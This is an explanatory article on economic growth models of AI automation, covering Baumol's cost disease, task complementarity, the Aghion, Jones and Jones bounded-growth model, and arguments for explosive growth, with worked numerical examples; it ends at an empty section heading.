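# Baumol's cost disease and the limits of AI-driven growth: the Aghion, Jones and Jones model and the replies to it

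## Baumol's cost disease and why the hardest tasks can limit growth

Baumol's cost disease is the tendency of activities whose productivity rises slowly to become more expensive over time and take a growing share of spending. William Baumol and William Bowen identified it in the mid-1960s while studying the finances of the performing arts (Gray, 2018). The idea entered the debate about artificial intelligence half a century later, when Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) asked in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* how growth would change if machines took over more and more human work, in both research and ordinary production. They set out conditions under which output could become infinite by a finite date, the "singularity" that some writers expected. They also showed that nearly complete automation could leave growth steady, because growth may depend less on what an economy does well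 than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

"Bounded growth" can mean several things in this debate. Output may have a ceiling, so that growth eventually stops. Output may rise forever while its growth rate stays below a ceiling. Or the growth rate may rise without limit while output stays finite at every date. An argument for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

### Baumol's two sectors

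Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, sorted economic activities by the role labour plays in them. In manufacturing, labour is a means to an end. The buyer of an air conditioner has no reason to care how many hours of work went into it, so manufacturers can cut the hours year after year. In teaching or live music, the labour is more or less the product. Five horn players performing a half-hour quintet work two and a half hours in total, and listeners would not want them to cut that to two. Baumol granted that the difference is one of degree (the jet aeroplane had made travelling lecturers more productive), but he thought it came from the nature of the activities and not from accidents of their history.

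The argument also assumes that wages in the two sectors rise together, since both hire from the same pool of workers. If wages and productivity in manufacturing both rise 2% a year, the cost of a manufactured article stays the same. In a sector with constant productivity, the same wage growth raises the cost of the product by 2% a year indefinitely, even if the sector is well managed.

The effect on the whole economy depends on how buyers respond. Suppose 100 workers either make shirts or cut hair, and each starts out producing one shirt or one haircut an hour. Output per shirt maker then rises 3% a year, output per barber never changes, and buyers always buy one haircut for every shirt, whatever the price.

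| Year | Workers making shirts | Shirts' share of spending | Price of a haircut, in shirts | Hourly output of each good | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50% | 1 | 50 | 1.5% a year |
| 50 | 19 | 19% | 4.4 | 81 | 0.5% a year |
| 100 | 5 | 5% | 19 | 95 | 0.1% a year |

Shirt makers become 19 times as productive over the century, but total output does not quite double. It can never reach 100 of each good, because all 100 workers would then have to be barbers, leaving no one to make shirts. In Baumol's general result for this case, output grows at the rate r/(1 + Ke^(rt)), where r is productivity growth in the fast sector, t is time and K is the initial ratio of slow-sector to fast-sector workers. This growth rate falls towards zero over time.

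Output has a ceiling here because the barbers never become more productive. If their productivity grew by 0.5% a year, total growth would gradually fall to 0.5% and stay there. Output would then rise forever, and only its long-run growth rate would have a ceiling.

Baumol thought buyers might cut back on haircuts as they became more expensive. If they cut back enough to keep spending shares constant, the ratio of haircuts to shirts falls towards zero, but half the workers go on making shirts, and growth, weighted by spending, stays at 1.5%. He observed that hand-made pottery and stately homes had become luxuries or disappeared, while higher education and retailing, which people were less willing to give up, absorbed a growing share of the nation's resources. So the cost disease lowers growth to the slow sector's rate only when people cannot easily do without that sector's product.

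### Tasks and the elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one thing can replace another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two quantities changes when their relative price changes by 1%. At σ = 0.5, a 10% fall in the relative price of shirts raises purchases of shirts, relative to haircuts, by only about 5%, so shirts take a smaller share of spending. At σ = 1 the shares stay the same, and above 1 the good that gets cheaper takes a larger share. Goods are called complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. Always buying one haircut per shirt is the extreme case, σ = 0. Many papers use ρ = (σ − 1)/σ instead, which is negative when σ is below 1.

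Research on automation applies this measure to tasks, the many activities that go into producing output, each of which people or machines can do. Making a phone, for instance, involves designing it, manufacturing the chips, assembling the parts, shipping the finished product and repairing it when it breaks. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, combine the outputs of tasks, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, into total output Y with a standard formula, here in its simplest version:

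Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.5, this task production function reduces to 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …. If there are two tasks and each has an output of 10, then 1/Y is 1/10 + 1/10, and total output is 5. If the output of one task becomes infinite, its term drops to zero and total output rises to 10. Doubling the output of both tasks from 10 to 20 would have the same effect on total output.

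The same thing happens at any σ below 1. The exponent (σ − 1)/σ is then negative, and an infinite quantity raised to a negative power is zero. If every task except task j has infinite output, every term except task j's vanishes and Y = Yⱼ. If the other tasks' output is large but finite, total output is lower than Yⱼ. When σ is 1 or more, infinite output in a single task makes total output infinite. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is therefore about whether the elasticity is above or below 1, and by how much.

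Economists call an essential task that limits total output in this way a weak link. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) traces the idea to Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model of 1993. Kremer named the model after the rubber seals that turned brittle in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Charles Jones, a co-author of both the 2017 paper and the work with Tonetti, illustrates the idea with a chain in an interview that McDowell (2026) published. If 17 of the chain's 20 links were made infinitely strong, the other three would still limit its strength. A literal chain has σ = 0, so it is only as strong as its weakest link. With σ between 0 and 1, improving a task that already goes well still adds to output, but by less and less.

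Jones's favourite example is computing. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, and that nobody has become 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

### What infinite productivity would be worth

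Jones and Tonetti derive how much output would rise if machines became infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changed. The increase depends only on σ and the share s of national income that those tasks earn today.

Raise both sides of the production function to the power (σ − 1)/σ. On the right there is now a sum with two parts, one from the improving tasks and one from all the rest. In competitive markets each part makes up the same fraction of the sum as its tasks' share of income. Infinite productivity wipes out the part that belongs to the improving tasks, so the sum shrinks to 1 − s of its old size. Turning the sum back into output means raising it to the power σ/(σ − 1), and so output rises by the factor

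(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1 and the factor is 1/0.98, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer, accounts for a third of GDP, or half of labour income. The table gives the factor for both cases and for one in which the infinitely productive tasks account for 95% of income.

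| σ | Software (s = 2%) | Cognitive work (s = 1/3) | Nearly everything (s = 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8,000 |

At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, infinite productivity in all cognitive work raises GDP by about 19% (they print 18%). At σ = 0.75, it more than triples GDP. Both values are below 1, so tasks are complements and weak links keep the gain from partial automation finite, but not necessarily small.

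The formula also holds the output of all other tasks fixed, which assumes that the accountants and programmers whom AI replaces do no other work. In practice, many would move to the tasks that still need people, which are the ones in short supply. Suppose cognitive workers are half the workforce, earn the same wages as everyone else and are just as good at the remaining human tasks, so that the output of those tasks doubles. In a rough calculation with the same production function, GDP then rises by about 48% instead of 19% at σ = 0.3, and by 100% instead of 50% at σ = 0.5. The higher figures are generous, because some workers will be less productive in their new jobs, but the fixed-output figures are too low as a forecast of GDP once workers have fully adjusted.

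The formula gives the size of a single rise in the level of output, but not how long the rise takes. The managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, writing on the blog Conversable Economist, expects changes of this size to take a few decades and calls the likely effect on growth modest. But a gain of 19% spread over 20 years adds nearly 0.9 percentage points to annual growth, which is a lot for an economy used to 2% growth. Once the gain is complete, growth falls back to whatever rate the remaining tasks allow.

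### Two facts that a growth model must fit

Automation is at least 200 years old, so any theory of how it affects growth must fit the historical record. Two features of that record matter most here.

Income per person in the United States has grown steadily since 1870, by about 2% a year. It fell far below that trend during the Great Depression but returned to it about a decade later. Over the same period the country adopted electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet, but Jones finds that none of them had a lasting effect on the growth rate.

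The other is the stability of the capital share, the part of national income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software rather than to workers. In the figures Jones and Tonetti use for American private business, the capital share was 35% in 1950 and 33% in both 1975 and 2000, before rising to 42% in 2023. They estimate that machines did about a third of all tasks in 1950 and nearly three quarters in 2000, yet the capital share hardly changed between those years.

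These facts fit poorly with the simplest model of automation, which the economist Joseph Zeira published in 1998. In Zeira's model σ = 1, so the capital share, α, rises in step with the automation of tasks, and long-run growth equals g/(1 − α), where g is the rate of general technical progress. If automation raises the capital share from one third to two thirds, growth doubles, for example from 2% to 4%. Aghion and colleagues point out that nothing like this happened in the 20th century.

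An elasticity below 1 could explain why the capital share has stayed steady despite automation. Automation still pushes the share up by giving machines more tasks, but the products of those machines get cheaper and take a smaller share of spending, as shirts did in the example. The two effects can roughly cancel. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo proposed another possible explanation in 2016, that people invent new tasks for human workers about as fast as machines take over old ones. The historical record is therefore consistent with weak links but does not prove that they exist.

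The 2% line is also not enough to predict what AI will do. In the interview with McDowell, Jones suggests that ideas get harder to find within any one technology, so growth would have slowed if electricity had not followed steam and computers had not followed electricity. AI might then be the next invention in the series, needed just to keep growth at 2%. Jones calls this a hypothesis, and also thinks it quite possible that AI will speed up growth. People kept doing some of the essential tasks throughout the 150 years, so the record has no example of an economy in which machines did them all.

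## The case for bounded growth: the Aghion, Jones and Jones model

### Zeira's model and its problems

Aghion, Jones and Jones started from a model unrelated to AI, which Zeira (1998) developed in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* to explain why some countries stay so much richer than others. Machines save labour but require more capital, so firms adopt them only in countries where productivity is already high. Adoption then makes those countries richer still.

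Aghion and colleagues apply a simple version of this model to one economy over time. Output is Y = AK^α L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labour, A is general technical progress and α is the weight of the automated tasks. If A grows at rate g, output per worker grows at g/(1 − α) in the long run, because investment multiplies the effect of technical progress. When A rises by 1%, output rises by 1%. Firms invest part of the extra output, so the capital stock eventually grows by 1% too, which adds another α% to output, and so on. The total effect is 1 + α + α² + … = 1/(1 − α) percent. Automation raises α and therefore the multiplier, so the model predicts that growth speeds up as more tasks are automated, which did not happen in the 20th century.

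Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, acknowledge two shortcomings of Zeira's 1998 model: labour's share of income falls to zero in the long run, and there is no growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more capital and labour cannot account for. They fix both by adding a steady stream of new tasks for people. But firms in their model take up every new task only if σ is above 1, whereas Aghion and colleagues keep the set of tasks fixed and put σ below 1. It is hard to combine new tasks with a σ below 1 because, as Jones and Tonetti point out, if tasks are complements, a new task may just be one more weak link, and adding it could lower output.

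### The race between automation and falling prices

In the 2017 model, machines do a share β of all tasks and people do the rest. Capital is spread evenly over the automated tasks, so each gets K/β, and each human task gets L/(1 − β) of labour. Putting these amounts into the task production function gives

Y = A[β(K/β)^ρ + (1 − β)(L/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes much simpler:

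A/Y = β²/K + (1 − β)²/L.

The automated share appears squared because automating more tasks both increases the fraction of tasks done by machines and leaves each of those tasks a smaller share of the capital stock.

The two terms on the right also give the division of income. The ratio of the capital share to the labour share is the first term divided by the second, or (β/(1 − β))² × L/K. If the automated share rises from 50% to 60%, the first factor rises from 1 to 2.25, so capital's income rises relative to labour's. But as the economy accumulates capital, the products of machines get cheaper and their share of spending falls. If capital per worker also rises 2.25-fold, income shares return to their original levels.

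The outcome of this race depends on how fast automation proceeds. Aghion and colleagues say that too little is known about how research leads to automation to determine that speed, so they assume various paths for β and work out the consequences. All of the model's implications for future growth depend on the path assumed.

In the same formula, automation with σ below 1 works like an increase in labour combined with a loss of capital, a result that Aghion, Jones and Jones call surprising. At σ = 0.5, going from 50% to 60% automation has the same effect on output as making every worker 56% more productive while destroying 31% of the capital stock. This happens because workers concentrate on fewer tasks, which are the scarce ones, while capital is spread over more. Output rises as long as each automated task gets more capital than each human task gets labour, because the economy is then using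 its plentiful input to relieve its scarce one. With σ above 1, the effects would be reversed, and automation would work like extra capital, as one might expect.

### If automation stops

Suppose automation stops permanently at some β and there is no other technical progress. As capital accumulates, the term β²/K shrinks toward zero, so output can never exceed L/(1 − β)² (taking A = 1). With one unit of labour, this limit is 100 at β = 0.9 and 10,000 at β = 0.99, compared with an output of 1 when people do every task.

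The ceiling is so sensitive to the last few tasks because two effects multiply. At 90% automation, each human task gets ten times as much labour as it would if people did everything. Human tasks are also only a tenth of the total, so their scarcity limits output a tenth as much. The actual economy would stop somewhat below the ceiling of 100 because capital wears out. If it invests 21% of output and 5% of its capital wears out each year, output levels off at about 81.

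This is a ceiling on output itself, as in Baumol's example with barbers who never improve, but it is high. An economy that went from no automation to 90% and then stopped automating would still become about 80 times richer. The ceiling also depends on σ. With 90% automation, it is 27 at σ = 0.3 instead of 100. If general technical progress continues at a rate g, the ceiling rises at that rate, so the long-run growth rate is limited but output is not.

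### If automation continues

If machines take over a constant fraction θ (theta) of the remaining human tasks each year, automation approaches completion but never reaches it. The number of human tasks falls at rate θ, the same workforce concentrates on those that remain, and long-run growth is θ/(1 − σ).

For example, suppose σ = 0.5 and θ = 1%, with investment at 21% of output and depreciation at 5% a year. Growth tends to 1%/0.5 = 2%. To grow at 2% and replace what wears out, the economy must invest an amount equal to 7% of its capital each year, and investment of 21% of output is just enough when capital is three times annual output. When β is close to 1, the capital share is output divided by capital, so it tends to 1/3. The table shows the path for an economy that begins with no automation and with capital at three times output.

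| Year | Tasks done by machines | Capital share | Output (year 0 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 50 | 39% | 5% | 2.6 |
| 100 | 63% | 13% | 6.4 |
| 300 | 95% | 30% | 280 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 33% | 15,000 |

Growth stays between 1.8% and 2% throughout. By year 500, people do less than 1% of tasks but still earn two thirds of all income, because their tasks are essential and everything else has become cheap. Aghion and colleagues' own simulation looks much the same. In it, too, automation starts at zero, the labour-augmenting effect grows at 2% a year, and the capital share ends at about one third.

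In this case output grows without limit, but its growth rate tends to a fixed value that depends on the speed of automation. If machines took over 2% of the remaining tasks each year instead of 1%, growth would tend to 4% instead of 2%. (If automation is very fast relative to investment, the result no longer holds and the capital share goes to 100%.) So the model's 2% growth comes from the choice of θ. Weak links explain why growth can stay steady during near-complete automation, but not why automation would be slow.

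The illustration also fits the past less well than its final numbers suggest. Its capital share rises from 4% to 18% over the range of automation that Jones and Tonetti estimate for the United States between 1950 and 2000, but the actual share barely moved in that period. The illustration's shares stabilize only after centuries, when nearly everything is automated.

### Adding better machines

Aghion and colleagues point out the larger problem that their balanced result requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress. In reality, farm machines took over tasks and also got better at tasks they already did, as the plough gave way to the tractor, the tractor to the combine harvester, and the combine harvester gained GPS.

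When Aghion, Jones and Jones add general technical progress of 2% a year and let automation advance at the pace that keeps the capital share constant, growth accelerates for as long as automation continues, which is 150 years in their simulation. In this case output growth equals g + β × (growth of capital). If output and capital grew at the same rate, that rate would have to be g/(1 − β), which is twice g when machines do half the tasks and four times g when they do three quarters. As β rises, growth has to rise too. A stable capital share in the past therefore doesn't guarantee stable growth in the future, even with σ below 1.

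A third simulation alternates 30 years of automation with 30 years of none, and produces periods of high capital share and slow growth like the one the United States had recently been through. But Aghion, Jones and Jones say that other parameter values would give a wide range of outcomes, in which the capital share could rise or fall from that point. Matching recent history is therefore a weak test of the model, because its parameters can be chosen so freely.

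Benjamin Jones, one of the 2017 authors, and Xiaojie Liu returned to the problem of better machines in 2024. Their central result, as Jones and Tonetti summarise it, is that growth can be steady long before machines do nearly everything. Automation raises the capital share, and better machines lower it. Automation also spreads capital more thinly, but better machines work like extra capital and can make up for this. If the two effects cancel exactly, only the labour-augmenting effect remains, which is what steady growth with steady income shares requires.

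In the illustration above, when machines do a third of all tasks, they would have to become 4% more productive each year to hold the capital share constant. The required rate falls to 2% when they do half of all tasks, and to about 0.7% when they do three quarters. If machines improved at these rates, growth would be 2% and the capital share one third from early on, instead of after several centuries.

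The 2017 paper had already mentioned this possibility and called it a seeming "knife-edge" case, since nothing in that model makes the two rates match. Jones and Liu went further by modeling automation as a result of innovation. But their own data don't fit this account easily, because they found that the average productivity of machines at their tasks had grown little in American manufacturing since 1960. They inferred this from industry data, and the finding depends on their assumption that automation and better machines were the only sources of productivity growth.

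### What capital shares show

If automation is a race between two forces, capital shares should show some trace of it. Aghion and colleagues found that the capital share had risen since about 2000 in many American industries, including farming, construction, chemicals, motor vehicles, telecommunications and retail. In education, health and government, it had been flat or had risen slightly since 1990, after a large fall between 1950 and 1980 that they could not explain.

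Data on robots allowed a more direct test. In 2014 the motor vehicle industry bought more than 56% of all new industrial robots, and no other industry bought as much as 12%. Across industries, Aghion, Jones and Jones found little correlation between the number of robots added from 2004 to 2014 and the change in the capital share. They also cite a study by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels covering 1993 to 2007, which found no systematic link between robots and income shares, though it did link robots to higher labour productivity. The capital share in transport equipment also differed widely between countries in 2014, from above 50% in the United States to around 20% in Britain.

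This evidence is weak support for the model, but it isn't strong evidence against it either. A model with two opposing forces is compatible with no correlation, and robots were still a small part of most industries' capital. Aghion and colleagues add that shares also move for reasons unrelated to automation, such as weaker unions, higher mark-ups and the growth of "superstar" firms that pay out little of their revenue in wages.

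Since then labour's share has fallen further. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put it at 52.8% of output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) index, the third-quarter figure was about 6% below the 2017 average. In the model, a falling labour share means that automation is raising capital's share faster than falling prices for automated goods are reducing it. That may be happening, but the other explanations remain possible, and the shares are now less stable than when the 2017 model was built to explain their stability.

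### Automating research

So far technical progress has come from outside the model. Aghion and colleagues next apply the same task structure to research, where the tasks include analysing data, running experiments and sequencing genomes. New ideas per year are

A^φ × F(capital, research labour),

where A is now the stock of ideas and F combines machines and researchers in the same way as before, with σ below 1. The exponent φ (phi) is the research feedback, the effect of existing knowledge on the making of new ideas. If φ is positive, past discoveries help. If it is negative, they make the next discovery harder. Whenever φ is below 1, a constant research effort produces slower and slower growth.

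If machines take over some research tasks and automation then stops, researchers concentrate on the remaining tasks and ideas come faster for a while. But capital keeps growing, so researchers become the scarce input, and in the long run the output of ideas depends on them. If φ is below 1, the level of ideas ends up higher than it would have been, but long-run growth returns to its old rate. A single round of automation would raise growth permanently only if φ = 1.

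Continuous automation is different. If machines take over a fraction θ of the remaining research tasks every year, the stock of ideas grows in the long run at the rate

(θ/(1 − σ) + n)/(1 − φ),

where n is the growth in the number of researchers. With θ = 1%, σ = 0.5 and φ = 0.5, ideas grow by 4% a year even if the number of researchers never changes. If that number also grows by 1% a year, growth is 6%, against 2% without automation. This matters because in earlier models of this type, long-run growth depended on a growing population. Here automation can take its place, by spreading the same researchers over an ever smaller number of tasks. Growth is still bounded in the sense that its rate settles down, but three times the old rate would be an enormous change.

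The formula holds only if capital grows faster than effective research labour, which is the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity gain from concentrating on fewer tasks. The example with a fixed number of researchers meets this condition, because capital and ideas both grow at 4% while effective research labour grows at 2%. Any φ above zero is enough to meet it.

The result changes if φ is negative. At φ = −1, the formula would have ideas and capital growing at 1% while effective research labour grew at 2%. Machines would then become the scarce input, and with a fixed number of researchers, growth would gradually fall towards zero, although ideas would keep accumulating. So continuous automation of research does not guarantee steady growth if the difficulty of finding ideas rises quickly enough.

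Whether AI could change φ depends on why research gets harder, and Aghion and colleagues distinguish two reasons. One is that each generation has more to learn before it can contribute, and an AI able to absorb far more knowledge than a person may not have that problem. The other is that the easiest discoveries are made first, which leaves harder ones for any later researcher, including a more capable AI.

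In an appendix, Aghion, Jones and Jones also argue that AI might end growth by destroying the incentive to innovate. In the appendix's model, each innovation takes two steps, the first done by machines and the second by people. They reason that if the first step became instantaneous, each new product would be displaced so fast that nobody would pay for the human step. The appendix's equations don't support this. As the wait for the first step shrinks to zero, the equations become those of the standard model that the appendix begins with. In that model, the second step still takes time, its inventor profits in the meantime, and growth continues.

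### Tasks that meet natural limits

In the cases above, growth is limited because people still have to do some of the tasks. Aghion and colleagues argue that growth can be limited even if AI could do everything people do. They give each task its own productivity and suppose that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, makes productivity infinite in some tasks but not all. With σ below 1, output then depends entirely on the remaining tasks.

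Aghion, Jones and Jones contrast computing with electricity generation. The Colossus machine of 1943 performed about 500,000 operations a second. In 2016 the Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight performed about 90 million billion, around 10^11 times as many. Over the same period power plants became only modestly more efficient, and Carnot's theorem limits the share of heat that any engine can turn into work. A plant that converts 40% of its heat into electricity can improve by at most a factor of 2.5, even if an AI designs it.

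The argument doesn't depend on any shortcoming of AI, so a more capable system wouldn't overcome it. But a limit on efficiency doesn't by itself limit output. An economy that cannot build a better power plant can build a second one, or put up solar panels, which use no heat engine. Aghion and colleagues accept that if machines could do all the remaining tasks cheaply, output might keep growing through capital accumulation alone, and that growth might even accelerate if those tasks could be improved somewhat. Natural laws would cap output only if some essential task could not be improved beyond a certain point and also depended on something the economy cannot make more of.

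## The case for explosive growth: what happens when the last tasks are automated

In the gradual-automation model, weak links limited growth because people always kept some of the essential tasks. Aghion and colleagues also work out what could happen if machines took over the last of these tasks, and they distinguish two outcomes. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a finite date. People who predict a "singularity" don't always make clear which they mean. Aghion and colleagues read the writer Vernor Vinge as expecting Type II and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts a singularity in 2045, as expecting Type I.

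Trammell and Korinek (2020) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that infinite output is presumably impossible, but so is growing at 2% forever. They treat both types of explosion as paths an economy might follow for some time, until land, energy or some other input that is now plentiful limits growth.

### The 2017 paper's four examples

In the first example, machines can do every task in ordinary production. Labour is then no longer a scarce input, and output is proportional to capital, Y = AK. If the economy invests a share s of output and a share δ of its capital wears out each year, output grows at the rate g + sA − δ, where g is the growth rate of A. With the previous section's figures (investment of 21%, depreciation of 5%, A = 1), growth is 16% a year even without technical progress, because machines produce more machines. If A also grows by 2% a year, the result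 is a Type I explosion, in which growth starts at 18%, reaches 39% when A has doubled after 35 years, and keeps rising.

The second example automates research instead. New ideas per year are then K × A^φ, with no researchers in the formula. Capital grows along with ideas, so Aghion and colleagues explain the result with a simpler equation that puts A in place of K:

dA/dt = A^(1+φ), which gives A(t) = (A₀^(−φ) − φt)^(−1/φ).

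If φ is above 0, the expression in brackets reaches zero at t* = 1/(φA₀^φ), and A becomes infinite. The initial growth rate is A₀^φ, so t* = 1/(φ × initial growth rate). With φ = 0.5 and initial growth of 2%, t* is 100 years. Ideas double in the first 29 years, and growth reaches 4% after 50 years and 20% after 90. Growth stays at 2% if φ is 0 and slows down if φ is negative.

Automating research can have a stronger effect on growth than automating production because everyone can use the same idea at once. Doubling both capital and ideas therefore more than doubles output. As long as research needs people, their limited number limits this growth.

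Both examples require full automation if σ is below 1. In the third example σ = 1, and partial automation can be enough. Let a be the share of production tasks that machines do and b the share of research tasks. In the simplest version, a Type II explosion follows if b/(1 − a) exceeds 1 − φ. At φ = 0.5, automating half of each is enough. At φ = −2, if machines do half of the research tasks, they must also do more than five sixths of the production tasks.

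As a approaches 1, b/(1 − a) grows without limit, so the condition holds at any φ. Trammell evaluated Aghion and colleagues' paper for The Unjournal, which publishes open reviews of research, and concluded that machines able to do all production and all research would always cause a Type II explosion, however fast ideas get harder to find. Trammell thought this could have been the headline result and noted that the paper does not quite state it.

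The fourth example begins with an AI that improves itself until its productivity in cognitive tasks becomes infinite. If physical tasks are essential and σ is below 1, this raises output only once, as in the first section's calculation. For output to explode, the AI must also raise productivity in physical tasks. Aghion and colleagues show that output would explode if physical innovation sped up along with cognitive ability, but they add that physical productivity may have a firm maximum.

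### How fast is too fast for balanced growth

Fast automation can change the economy a great deal even if it is never complete. In the previous section's example with σ = 0.5, growth approaches twice the automation rate θ. The capital share approaches growth plus depreciation, divided by the investment share, which at θ = 8% is (16% + 5%)/21% = 1. Automating faster than this cannot raise long-run growth, because even a fully automated economy grows at only 21% − 5% = 16%.

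| Remaining tasks automated each year (θ) | Long-run growth | Capital share | Wage growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 33% | 2% |
| 4% | 8% | 62% | 8% |
| 8% | 16% | 100% | 16% |
| 12% | 16% | 100% | 8% |
| 20% | 16% | 100% | 0% |

At θ = 8%, half of the remaining human work disappears about every nine years. Growth is eight times its usual rate, but the growth rate levels off and output is finite at every date, so this is not an explosion of either type.

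When the rate of automation is between 8% and 16%, labour's share of income falls to zero, although wages keep rising. Above 16%, automation is faster than capital accumulation, because capital cannot grow by more than 16% a year. There are then too few machines for all the tasks that machines could do, so people go back to doing some of those tasks, and an extra worker becomes interchangeable with an extra machine.

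Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh studied this second situation in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a skilled person. In their simulations, automation is completed in finite time. Wages first rise, then fall, and stagnate at a low level once labour and capital are substitutes. Korinek and Trammell later cautioned that the final wage level depends on assumptions that existing data cannot test.

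### Automating production and automating research

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) was subtitled "A guide to the vast range of possibilities" in its first version, and those possibilities included lower and even negative growth. In the September 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek conclude more firmly that fully automating production would "robustly" and dramatically raise growth, while automating research alone might not. They don't estimate how likely either scenario is.

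Trammell and Korinek argue that automating production does not require machines to get cheaper. If a robot that can do any job costs a fixed amount, rising wages will eventually make it cheaper than a worker. New tasks would not prevent this, because people have a finite set of abilities, and machines with all of them could do the new tasks too. They conclude that rapid growth will probably arrive at some point if such machines are possible, whatever they cost. The argument does not imply a date, and it would fail if some essential task required a person.

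In the main case, natural resources reduce the effect but don't remove it. Suppose land (standing for all natural resources) earns 5% of income and σ between land and everything else is 1. Full automation of production then raises capital's share from 33% to 95%. Long-run growth is the rate of technical progress divided by one minus that share, so the multiplier on technical progress rises from 1.5 to 20. An economy used to 2% growth would grow at a constant rate of about 27% a year, which is not an explosion. But if machines also did more than 15% of research, the third example's condition would hold at φ = −2, and growth would explode despite the limited land.

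With σ below 1, land's share of income would rise towards 100% and land would hold growth back. Trammell and Korinek consider this remote, because resources earn less than 5% of income and humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth. They also cite estimates that energy is hard to replace in the short run but easier over longer periods. These estimates are only partly reassuring, because very fast growth would leave the economy less time to adapt.

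The case for explosive growth from automating research alone is weaker because ideas have been getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and co-authors estimated in 2020 how much research effort it takes to keep technology improving. If twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas, their estimate means φ is about −2. With human researchers and 1% population growth, long-run growth is then 1%/(1 − φ), or 0.33% a year. Past growth was faster partly because the number of researchers grew so much. Fully automating research raises long-run growth to 1%/(−φ), or 0.5% a year.

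The gain is small because each doubling of ideas multiplies the effort needed to sustain growth by eight, while the capital available for research only doubles. Population growth has to make up the difference, so economic growth would fade away if the population stayed constant.

These are long-run rates, and Trammell and Korinek expect a burst of faster growth before the economy settles into them. They calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of these chips has doubled about every ten months. The burst might also speed up the invention of machines that automate production.

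They give several reasons why AI research might have a higher φ than human research. An AI system can grow larger, whereas a research team can only add separate brains that communicate slowly. A larger system might also consider combinations of ideas too large for any person. Developers could copy their best model any number of times, while the growing human research workforce has had to take in less able people. One estimate puts φ at about −0.67 without that decline in ability. Automated research would then bring long-run growth of 1.5%, which is three times as much as before but not explosive.

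The figures for computing are much higher. Semiconductor efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the industry's research workforce, which corresponds to a φ of 0.8, well above the threshold of zero. Software also seems to be above zero. But these figures are calculated as if each industry's own researchers made all of its progress, although some of it probably came from discoveries elsewhere. AI researchers may also need data that only real-world activity generates, in which case their output could not grow much faster than the economy.

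*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes such connections between industries. In its model, discoveries in one field make research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. No single field has to meet this condition on its own, so a pessimistic estimate of φ for the whole economy does not rule out explosive growth.

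### Running out of ideas, rewards or savings

Aghion, Jones and Jones list the difficulty of finding ideas as one of their main objections to a singularity. The objection is strong against an explosion driven by research alone, but weaker if machines also do all production. Trammell notes that growth would then rise without limit as long as technology kept improving without limit, however slowly. If there were a last useful idea, growth would stop rising, but in the first example machines could still multiply at a constant rate until resources ran short.

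Research may also be hard to speed up because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. In that case, adding researchers speeds up progress only up to a maximum rate. Trammell and Korinek reply that better AI systems might raise that maximum, though they accept that this is speculation.

Another objection, from the 2017 paper's appendix, is that AI could slow or even end growth by removing the reward for the research steps that still need people. Trammell and Korinek point out that many standard models contain a milder version of this problem. In these models, research already needs only capital, yet growth does not explode, because research stops speeding up once doing more of it would be unprofitable. This is a good reason to doubt an explosion driven by private research alone, but it does not rule out one driven by automated production, where steady technical progress is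 enough for a Type I explosion.

People might also save less. Benzell (2023), in *Evaluation 1 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, criticises the 2017 paper for assuming a constant saving rate. In Benzell's own work, young people save out of their wages and retired people spend. Automation moves income from the young to the retired, and investment can fall so far that output ends up lower than before. In the first example, if investment fell from 21% to 10% of output, growth without technical progress would fall from 16% to 5%. If investment fell to 5% of output, that growth would stop. Aghion and colleagues replied that they agreed with all of the evaluators' points.

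Trammell and Korinek argue that lower saving could not stop an explosion. When machines do all the work, the interest rate equals the productivity of capital, A, and rises with it. The reward for postponing consumption eventually becomes so large that people invest enough for growth to keep accelerating, unless they become ever less willing to postpone consumption as they get richer. This argument assumes an investor who plans for the whole future, so it does not fully answer Benzell, whose savers have finite lives and depend on wages. Some evidence does count against Benzell, since people who live mainly on capital income currently save a larger share of their income than wage earners do.

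### Work that growth can do without

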